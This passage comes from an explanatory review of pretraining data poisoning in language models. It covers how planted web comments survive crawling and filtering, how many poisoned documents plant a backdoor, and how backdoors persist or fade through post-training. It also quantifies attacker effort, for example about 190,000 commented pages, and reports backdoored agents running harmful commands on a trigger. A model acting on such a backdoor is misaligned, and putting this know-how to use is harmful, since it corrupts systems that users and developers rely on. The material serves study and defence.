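HalfLife treats inclusion as a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

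A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after crawling and extraction. It then enters the training set only if the page passes the filters.

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and detected comments on 3.4 percent of them. On stored copies of these pages, they replaced the real comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. Applied to 100,000 crawled pages, their results work out like this:

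| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5 percent. The paper's stage estimates multiply to 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent, although its introduction gives 0.15 percent. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

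Most of the losses had little to do with the planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for pages with planted comments, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. The rule-based and language filters together passed about 12 percent of the pages with planted comments, while the corresponding filters in Dolma 3 passed about 15 percent of all documents.

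The 0.13 percent is an average over all crawled pages, including the 96.6 percent where the researchers found no comments. Once an attacker has placed a comment on a page, the comment's chance of reaching the corpus is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent. An attacker would therefore have to post on many more pages than they hoped to poison, but could skip pages without comments.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067 percent. The comparison shows that comments are a serious route for poisoned text, but the comparison is loose because 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067 percent is a share of the documents left after filtering. To reach 0.13 percent, an attacker would also have to comment on every page that allowed it. A comment of 37.5 words is a small part of most web pages, so the share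 of poisoned text would be far lower than the share of poisoned documents.

### Limits of the estimate

Graf and colleagues tested posting on copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, running on their own machines with the default settings, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The comments appeared in the extracted text. But a real site may have spam filters, moderators or posting limits that don't show in the page's code. Some comments would never appear, and others would be removed before a crawler came, so the estimate is probably too high for many sites.

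Some sites also require an account to comment. In a separate count, Graf's group found comment systems on 372,883 pages, but only 84,429, about 23 percent, accepted comments without an account. The 0.13 percent may not need to be cut by the same proportion, because the main estimate may already be roughly right for pages where a stranger can post without an account. The group's count covered 100 archive files, which would hold about two million pages at the size of recent crawls. Pages with open forms would then make up about 4 percent of the total, close to the 3.4 percent in the main estimate.

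The 0.13 percent figure is also uncertain because Common Crawl stood in for the crawlers of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Dolma 3 filters stood in for their private ones. A company may collect different pages, remove comments or set a much higher standard for quality, but its filters may also be weaker in some places. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the figure is too high or too low for a commercial model.

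### Text from anti-AI tools in real archives

Some evidence comes from text that people actually put online. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of tools that opponents of AI have built, including Poison Fountain, and studied tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from each of eight web addresses that Reddit users had publicly identified as serving such text.

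Three of the eight addresses turned up in the archives from January to June 2026, with a total of 564 different documents. A tarpit called Nepenthes supplied 495 of these, a blogger's home-made tarpit 55 and Poison Fountain 14. The main purpose of a tarpit is to waste a crawler's time, so only the 14 Poison Fountain documents are clearly attempts at poisoning. That is a tiny number in archives of about two billion pages each. The other five addresses supplied nothing, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because it produced its text only when a browser ran the page's scripts.

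Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. It was grammatical-looking nonsense that placed the Red Sox, a baseball team, "outside of the population of Las Vegas". Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the period the researchers searched, and in their own tests 3 percent of archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters, so they expected to find about one. Nobody wrote the page to teach a model anything in particular, but it shows that text from an anti-AI tool can get into a corpus that developers use.

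The same study also shows how much depends on the choice of filters. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and put the text through their reproductions of three pipelines: DCLM, FineWeb and C4, an older web corpus. They did the same with genuine technical documentation and a sample of unfiltered web pages. These are the shares that survived:

| Type of text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
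|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |

The unfiltered pages did badly partly because only 28 percent of them were in English. Still, the survival of the Poison Fountain text varied about five-hundredfold between pipelines, so the 5.5 percent that Graf and colleagues measured with one set of filters could be far too high or too low for another. Survival also depended on formatting, ranging from zero to 92 percent under FineWeb when Zhang and colleagues changed only the page format of some machine-generated nonsense.

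Three annotators checked a sample of Poison Fountain's text and found at least one error in about 70 percent of the text documents. The filters that removed Poison Fountain's text did so for reasons other than these errors. Most of the removals came from a single rule about the form of the text, and this rule removed genuine documentation even more often.

The results for program code were worse. The filters of StarCoder2, a pipeline for code, passed 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of the poisoned code had defects before filtering, and the share was about the same afterwards. However, StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one.

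### Why advertisements fail

An advertiser can pay a network to show the same message on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues used HalfLife to test whether this is an easier way to put text on other people's pages, and found that it does not work for the usual kind of online advertisement, which an automatic auction selects while the page is loading.

The first obstacle is timing, because Common Crawl saves the code that a website's server sends and doesn't run the scripts that start the advertising auction. The researchers examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93 percent were empty placeholders, nearly all the rest were signals they could not classify, and 0.15 percent were image banners. They found no text advertisements.

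A crawler that runs scripts, as a browser does, will load the advertisements but still not collect their text. When Graf's group reloaded 10,000 of the pages this way, 76 percent of the slots filled with content inside a separate frame from another website. Browsers keep such frames apart from the main page for security, so the advertiser's words were not in the page's own text. Another 5.6 percent of the slots contained text in the page itself, but none of it came from advertisers; it was topic suggestions from Google and stray code.

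This result does not cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a site's owner approves and publishes as part of the page. A crawler could collect those like any other text, but an advertiser would need each publisher's agreement, which makes it harder to reach many sites.

### Smaller languages and open corpora

The same amount of tampered text makes up a larger share of a small corpus than of a large one. Ten thousand poisoned pages would be 0.001 percent of a billion-document corpus, but 1 percent of a million-document one. Graf and colleagues therefore expect languages with little text online to be more exposed to poisoning. They did not measure this, because their filters discarded non-English pages. Developers who have little text in a language probably also need to keep a larger share of it.

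Carlini and colleagues repeated their frontrunning estimate for 35 other language editions of Wikipedia and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was that 8.2 percent of articles could be poisoned, and the highest was 25.3 percent. The Spanish, Danish and Italian editions were about as easy to poison as the English one. Smaller editions tended to have more predictable snapshots. These estimates describe the old snapshot system. Multilingual datasets also rely more on Wikipedia, and the early model multilingual BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia text in 104 languages.

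Open corpora may also be more exposed because their developers, such as those of Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb, publish their sources and filtering tools. An attacker can therefore find out what they collect and test a text before posting it. It is unclear how much this helps. Graf and colleagues tried to use the public filters to help their own comments survive, but made no significant progress.

Openness also makes poisoned text easier to find. Zhang and colleagues could search FineWeb for the Nepenthes page because anyone can download FineWeb. Only a commercial developer can check whether its private corpus contains the same page.

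## How much poison is needed and how long it lasts

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by its poison rate, the share of the training tokens or documents that the attacker controls. If an attack needs a fixed rate, a huge corpus protects its developer, because the attacker has to place more text as the corpus grows. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 5.93 billion tokens, about two and a half times as much text as the training mix took from Wikipedia. A larger corpus gives no such protection if an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, called the poison count. Recent experiments support the fixed-count view for simple backdoors, though not for every kind of damage.

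### Poisoning 0.1 percent of the data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data could still affect a model after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In most runs 0.1 percent of the tokens, or 100 million, came from poisoned documents that imitated conversations with an assistant. The team then gave every model clean post-training, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four aims, and all but the last used a trigger:

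| Aim | Behaviour the attacker wants | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The model writes nonsense | Nonsense in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | The model repeats the text in its context, which may be private | More text leaked than with a handwritten extraction prompt, except in the smallest model |
| Jailbreaking | The model complies with harmful requests | No consistent increase in harmful answers |
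| Belief manipulation | The model prefers a chosen product or a false claim | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The poison affected the jailbreaking models, which often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present, but it did not produce the behaviour the attacker wanted. The researchers suspected that models with so little training could not learn behaviour that complicated.

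For the nonsense attack, the team also tried lower rates. Poisoning 0.01 percent of the data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1 percent. A rate of 0.001 percent, or one million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training, but 0.0001 percent did not. The team counted an answer as nonsense if its perplexity was above 100. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty −log p per token, so a value of 100 means that the scoring model assigned the tokens a typical probability of 1 percent.

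Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of a model's training data through Wikipedia alone. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that well-timed edits could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3 percent of an earlier open corpus, so Zhang and colleagues calculated that about 0.27 percent of that corpus could be poisoned. Wikipedia supplies only 0.04 percent of the training tokens in Dolma 3, so the same calculation now gives 0.0026 percent, far less than 0.1 percent.

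The experiment also did not settle whether the effect of poisoning depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned tokens. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.1 percent always meant 100 million poisoned tokens.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the corpus by keeping the number fixed as the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The training data therefore grew from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, while the poison stayed at 100, 250 or 500 documents. They also trained the two smaller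 models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They ran each of the eight combinations of model and data with three amounts of poison and three random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test for the backdoor, the researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for models of every size. With 100 documents, no model reliably learned the backdoor.

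The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. (This is more than the recipe suggests, probably because random tokens from one vocabulary break into several tokens in another.) The poison rates were therefore:

- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035 percent for the 600-million model
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion model

The largest model learned the backdoor even though the poisoned share of its training data was about one twenty-second of the smallest model's. The number of documents needed is still only approximately constant. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study, in which its researchers took part, show that 250 documents affected the smallest model latest and least. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the differences mostly disappeared.

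The runs with half and twice the data are the clearest evidence against the idea that poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data, because they changed the amount of clean text but not the model. Across this fourfold range, the backdoor appeared after the model had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents. In the two largest models, it appeared after about 100 to 125, which would explain why a total of 100 was not enough.

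The results of Souly's group also fit those of Zhang's group when compared by the number of poisoned tokens rather than the poisoning rate. In Zhang's experiment, one million poisoned tokens worked and 100,000 had no clear effect. In Souly's, 420,000 worked and 168,000 (the total for 100 documents) did not. The comparison is rough because Zhang's group tested its models after post-training and Souly's group tested its models before.

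### Language switching and fine-tuning

Making a model write nonsense is a crude attack, so Souly and colleagues also tried to make one switch from English to German when a trigger appeared in the text. Training many large models from scratch would have been too expensive, so they continued pretraining a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

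The model needed more poisoned examples in total when a single training step contained many of them. The researchers suggest that a model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments towards the new behaviour, and that it makes fewer when the examples are packed together. In one test, each step contained 1,024 examples, all poisoned, and the attack became strong after four steps. That took about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. The figure of 250 applies to one attack and one way of spreading the poison, and other attacks may need many more documents.

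The group found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80 percent success at every dataset size.

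For GPT-3.5 Turbo they fitted the attack success rate, ASR, with this formula, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the formula for β shows that, for 80 percent success, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the necessary count by only about 17 percent. The rounded constant 0.9 gives counts below those the team observed, but it does not affect this percentage. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

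The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number that is enough in one developer's training run may therefore be too few in another's, even when the data is the same.

### Why the count may matter more than the share

In the lighthouse example, pages with the word "white" counteract pages with "green". A rare trigger that appears only in the attacker's documents has no such competition, because no clean page shows the model what normally follows it. Extra clean pages about cooking or football probably do little to weaken the link, though they may weaken it indirectly because all training changes the same parameters. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this could offset some of the dilution.

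Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's behavior from unrelated output. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question contained the first name, and never otherwise.

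The poisoned lists alone left it unclear whether the German habit went with the name or with the task of continuing lists. The clean lists showed that the task did not call for German, which left the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple model, in which L is the strength of the backdoor:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and with q at 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, however, no amount of clean data can raise L above about 0.06. Clean data helps the attacker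 only when there are enough poisoned examples, and in the real experiment the model needed about 500 poisoned lists.

This supports the idea that the poison rate is a poor measure of danger, but the group tested only fine-tuning of small language models and an image classifier. The clean data also had to resemble the poison, since replacing the number lists with general instructions produced no German. Once training steps averaged fewer than one poisoned example, extra clean data weakened the backdoor again. Poisoned examples are usually that sparse in pretraining. If someone spread 250 poisoned documents over the roughly 1.5 million steps of the smaller Olmo 3 run, one would appear about every 6,000 steps.

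The rate still matters when the aim is to make a model worse for everybody, as Poison Fountain's organisers want. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on data with different shares of corrupted tokens and compared them with clean models of the same design. They measured the damage as Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed this rule:

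Δ ≈ C·ε^a

In this formula, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The simplest theory predicts that a is 2, because a fully trained model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, where a small shift in the parameters raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues found exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and during training. They propose that rare but informative examples cause the difference, though they present this as a hypothesis for real language models. Either way, doubling the clean data while leaving the poison unchanged would roughly halve ε and reduce the damage.

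### How many pages an attacker would need

If n poisoned documents are enough and each attempt reaches the corpus with probability p, an attacker needs about n/p attempts. With the 250 documents from the Souly experiment and the 0.13 percent inclusion probability for comments, the attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need between 100,000 and one million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

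This figure combines two experiments with very different texts. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens at a typical four tokens for every three words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of this length would plant the same backdoor. If the total number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 34 times as many comments. The following table compares these requirements for a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, assuming that every comment has 50 tokens:

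| What the attack needs | Poisoned tokens | Comments in the corpus | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of all tokens | 5.93 billion | 119 million | 91 billion |
| 0.001% of all tokens | 59 million | 1.2 million | 910 million |
| 420,000 tokens | 420,000 | 8,400 | 6.5 million |
| 250 documents of any length | 12,500 | 250 | 190,000 |

Common Crawl's June 2026 archive held 2.10 billion pages, so no attacker could reach the figure in the first row. The last two rows are far more realistic, and the true figure for a simple backdoor may lie between them. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post only about 220,000 comments for the third row and 6,500 for the last.

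But even 220,000 may be too low for the nonsense attack. Graf's group measured inclusion with readable questions and answers, and random tokens would probably pass the quality filters less often. The group also tested having another model rewrite web pages before training, which removed the nonsense-type poison but preserved the meaning of about two thirds of the planted opinions.

Anthropic argues that the finding that a small number of poisoned documents is enough helps attackers less than it seems to, because getting chosen text into a training set was already the harder part. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

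### Longer training and harder behaviours

Developers train many current models on much more text for their size than Souly's group did. The smaller Olmo 3 model saw about 850 tokens per parameter in its main run, compared with 10 to 40 in the group's 72 models. In the Olmo 3 corpus, 250 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each would make up about 0.000007 percent of the text, less than a twentieth of the lowest rate that worked in the experiment. The backdoor might still form, since a fourfold change in the amount of data made so little difference to the smaller models. But the model might instead forget each poisoned document during the thousands of clean training steps before the next one appears.

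*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the attack produced only gibberish and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The result therefore does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Anthropic, too, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and ignoring safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

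An experiment from October 2026 suggests that harder behaviours need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command. They used 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced nonsense in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for only 1.4 percent of the prompts. This rose to 20 percent when poison made up 0.1 percent of the corpus, or 100 million tokens. The 1.4 percent result comes from a single run, and the team tested the agent after full post-training, so some of the gap may be due to the backdoor fading during that training rather than to the difficulty of the behaviour.

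### Fading under clean training

An attacker cannot choose when a model is trained on the poisoned text, and the rest of the pretraining data may be clean. Souly and colleagues tested how this affects a backdoor by planting the language-switching backdoor in Pythia and then training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate fell slowly. The backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been spread through training. One faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so early fading does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

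In a separate run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger, but a little clean training nearly eliminated these mistakes. A tester would then be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

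When all the poison came at the beginning of the fine-tuning dataset, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

### What survives post-training

Three of the four attacks by Zhang's group outlasted post-training, but Souly and colleagues easily removed their language-switching backdoor. They trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it to almost nothing in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the clean examples addressed the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot choose examples to match it.

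Post-training may remove a behaviour when it trains the model to do the opposite. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which would explain why the jailbreaking attack failed. Ordinary example answers don't train a model to respond sensibly to a strange trigger, which would explain why the nonsense attack survived. This explanation fits both experiments, but neither group tested it directly.

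Studies from 2026 that planted backdoors during fine-tuning point in different directions:

- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor with a success rate above 90 percent that clean preference training switched off.
- In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean example answers reduced the success of an ordinary backdoor from 100 to 40 percent in a model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then failed to remove the rest, and the rate ended at 44 percent.
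- *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive beforehand. The poison made up less than 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples.

The last result means that a developer who tests a model before reinforcement learning could find no backdoor and still release a model with a working one. However, poison in fine-tuning data arrives late and concentrated. A backdoor from scattered web pages might be weaker by the time post-training begins, or the longer pretraining might have made it more persistent.

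### The dispute over model size

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) was an early paper to claim that they are. In it, 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. But the study covered only three models, and a second experiment gave a different pattern.

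Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned harmful answers and political bias faster. The trend was similar for a backdoor that inserted a security flaw into code, but it was not statistically significant. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, larger versions learned less from the poison. The researchers could not tell whether the large versions were unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

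The pretraining studies disagree more sharply, especially about what remains after post-training:

| Study | What stayed the same across sizes | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Poison rate and amount of data | More context extraction, no clear trend for the other attacks |
| Souly and colleagues | Number of poisoned documents | About equal before post-training |
| Graf and colleagues | Poison rate | About equal before post-training at 0.1%, weaker after it |
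| Hu and colleagues | Poison rate and amount of data | Stronger after post-training |

Graf's group planted a preference for one brand over another. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 percent of the effect after post-training. The largest, with 1.3 billion, kept about 14 percent, even though its corpus was 20 times as large and so contained 20 times as much poison. In the agent experiment by Hu's group, which used a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the final success rate instead rose with model size, from 13 percent at 600 million parameters to 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 93 percent at 4 billion.

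The two studies cover overlapping model sizes, so size alone cannot explain the difference, but the kind of behaviour might. A brand preference has no trigger and can affect ordinary conversation, so clean example answers may weaken it, and a larger model may learn more from those answers. The agent backdoor appears only in particular situations that clean post-training may never include, and a larger model may be better at retaining a rule that was rare in its training data. Hu's group suggests a similar explanation for its own result.

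Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. This fits the account, but they had planted the backdoors through fine-tuning. A better test would be to plant both a brand preference and a triggered backdoor in the same series of models and give them identical post-training. If the account is right, the preference should fade more in larger models and the backdoor should fade less.

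## Why poisoning does not directly damage a system

Training on poisoned text changes what a model writes but does not damage the computers that train or run it. The claim that poisoning does not directly damage a system is therefore easy to defend for computers and online services. It is harder to defend for the model itself, which can become unreliable or less capable while everything around it works normally.

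### The case for the claim

The argument has four premises:

1. The attacker does not alter any file on the developer's computers.
2. The training program runs as designed.
3. The service stays available.
4. Ordinary tests show nothing wrong.

Someone who writes "The lighthouse at Orrin Bay is green" under a travel article only adds text to a website that accepts comments. A crawler copies the page, and the developer's software saves it in the corpus. The model's parameters end up different, but the developer's training program writes them. An attacker could also break into the developer's storage and edit the corpus, but poisoning does not require this.

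The training program isn't faulty either. It adjusts the parameters to predict the text better, whether the text is true or false. It would have a bug if it trained the model to predict "white" from a sentence that says "green".

Poisoning changes the values of the parameters but not their number. Producing a token therefore takes the same amount of calculation with θ′ as with θ, so the service stays available and the chatbot answers just as quickly.

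The premise about tests is the weakest of the four, because it depends on what the poison changed. A change that affects most answers will show up in most tests, but a change that affects few answers may not. Suppose one question in a million concerns the lighthouse, and the developer tests the model on 10,000 random questions. The chance that any of them concerns the lighthouse is about 1 percent. If the model has a backdoor and no test question contains the trigger, the tests will not find it. Poisoned AI agents can score as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

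If all four premises hold, nobody comes to harm until the model produces an output and someone acts on it. For example, a model that has learned the wrong colour for a lighthouse harms nobody until a boat's crew asks it about landmarks, looks out for a green tower and sails past the white one.

The people affected may never see the text that caused the error. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) contrasts this with propaganda, which has to reach its audience to have an effect. A poisoned model can pass on the manipulation through a search result, a summary or a recommendation from a tool that people already trust. The primer cites a 2018 study on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust for each patient. The study showed that small, targeted changes to medical data could mislead a clinical model. The computer would not be damaged, but a patient could be badly hurt if a doctor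 followed the model's advice.

Indirect harm can be serious, and it does not always require a person to believe the model. If the model controls an AI agent that can run commands, the agent could delete files by itself. This damage would still depend on the model's output and on the permissions somebody had given the agent.

### Four meanings of damage

Whether the claim is true depends on what "damage" means. Leaving aside the legal meaning, the word can refer to at least four things:

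| Meaning of damage | Example outside AI | Does poisoning cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken hardware or code | A burnt-out processor or corrupted program | Not directly, though an agent's actions might |
| Lost availability | A website that stops responding | Usually not |
| Lost integrity | A bank record that someone has secretly changed | Yes |
| Lower ability | A translation program that makes more mistakes | Sometimes, depending on the poison and its amount |

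The claim is strongest for hardware and code. Replacing the processors or reinstalling the software would not help, because neither is at fault.

Availability is less clear, because a service can respond without being useful. The nonsense attack by Zhang, Rando and colleagues is a form of denial of service. The server would reply on time, and software that checks whether the service is running would report no problem, but a user whose question contained the trigger would get nothing usable. That user has arguably lost the service, although everyone else still has it.

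Poisoning can also make a service unavailable if the developer discovers the problem and withdraws the model. Restoring the latest backup would not help, because it would contain the same poisoned parameters. The developer would need an older clean model, a way to train the behaviour out, or a new training run, which can take weeks and be very expensive even though no equipment is broken.

### Has a poisoned model lost its integrity?

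The strongest objection to this claim is that a poisoned model has lost its integrity even if it runs perfectly. In computer security, integrity roughly means that nobody has changed a system's data or programs without permission, so the owner can rely on them. If a thief changes a bank account's balance from 500 to 5,000 dollars, the bank's computers still work and the account is still available, but most people would say the thief had damaged the bank's records. Similarly, a poisoned model's software works, but some of what the model has learned is wrong. Hershkovitz likewise writes that the reliability of AI "depends on the integrity of the data" from which it learns.

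A defender of the claim can reply that nobody changed the model without permission. The thief altered the bank's record, but the developer chose to collect the poisoned page and train on it. The parameter file is exactly what the training program produced, and if the developer published a cryptographic hash of it, every user's copy would match that hash.

A matching hash shows that nobody changed the model file after training, but integrity also includes whether the model learned what the developer wanted, which a hash cannot show. A developer who collects public text has not agreed to let strangers plant behaviours in a model, just as a shop that invites customer reviews has not agreed to accept fake ones.

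A better reply is that honest errors change a model's parameters just as lies do, and every large model has learned some false statements from people who were merely mistaken. If any learned error means that a model has lost its integrity, then every model trained on the web has lost it, and we can't use the word to distinguish poisoned models from the rest.

But this only shows that integrity cannot mean freedom from error. A bank needs to correct a wrong balance whether a clerk mistyped it or a thief altered it, but only in the second case has someone else gained control over the records. Similarly, an outsider who poisons a model decides part of what it will do, and may choose the case in which a wrong answer is most useful to them.

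The objection succeeds because poisoning compromises the model itself during training, before anyone has asked it a question, and leaves the developer with a product that may be unsafe to use. Poisoning does not directly break machines and rarely stops a service, and the harm to users also depends on the model's later outputs.

### How much ability a model loses

Some poison makes a model worse at its ordinary work, which is the aim of protest projects such as Poison Fountain. In September 2026, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan published the most direct measurements of this loss. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one on the same number of tokens with the same training schedule. The poisoned documents imitated conversations in which a trigger led to either random characters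 or French text.

In their power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, the exponent a determines how quickly the damage Δ (the relative rise in perplexity on clean text) shrinks as the poison rate ε falls:

| Exponent a | Damage left after a tenfold cut in the poison rate | Cut in the poison rate that reduces damage tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.2-fold |
| 1 | 10% | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 32% | 100-fold |

Suppose a poison rate of 1 percent raises perplexity by 10 percent, and a developer's filters cut the rate to 0.1 percent. Perplexity is then 0.1 percent above the clean model's if the exponent a is 2, but 3.2 percent above if a is 0.5. With a small exponent, filters have to remove nearly all the poison to make much difference.

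The fitted exponent started at about 1 in both the smaller and larger models. During training, it fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose towards a value between 1 and 2 in the larger ones.

### Why the exponent was unexpected

Standard theory gives an exponent of 2. Imagine a model with a single parameter θ, whose loss on clean text is ½h(θ − θ₀)². The loss is lowest at θ₀, and h says how steeply it rises on either side. Poison pulls the parameter away from θ₀ with a force of εg, where g is the strength of the pull. The parameter settles where this pull balances the slope, at a distance of εg/h from θ₀. The loss on clean text then rises by:

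½h × (εg/h)² = ε²g²/2h

Twice as much poison moves the parameter twice as far and does four times the damage. For small changes, the relative rise in perplexity nearly equals the rise in the loss, so it follows the same rule. Halder and colleagues proved that this argument also works with many parameters if the clean model has reached a well-defined minimum and the loss changes smoothly with the poison rate. Under those conditions the exponent cannot be a fraction, but their experiments produced fractional exponents, so at least one of the conditions did not hold.

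The proposed explanation is that training stops before the model has learned everything it could. Suppose the parameter is still a distance e from θ₀ when training ends, and poison pushes it a further εs in the same direction. The loss on clean text rises by heεs + ½hε²s². The first term is proportional to ε and the second to ε², so fitting a power law over a range where both terms matter can give an exponent between 1 and 2. In a large model, some parameters affect the loss so weakly that training barely determines their values, and poison increasingly influences these parameters as training continues.

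Exponents below 1 are stranger. The team found some in a simplified statistical model that it could solve exactly, in which a few rare examples carry a lot of information. The model limits the influence of any single example with a cap, τ. A low cap guards against poison but also discards useful information. When each parameter has only a few clean examples, one version of the model gives:

damage = K/τ² + Mετ²

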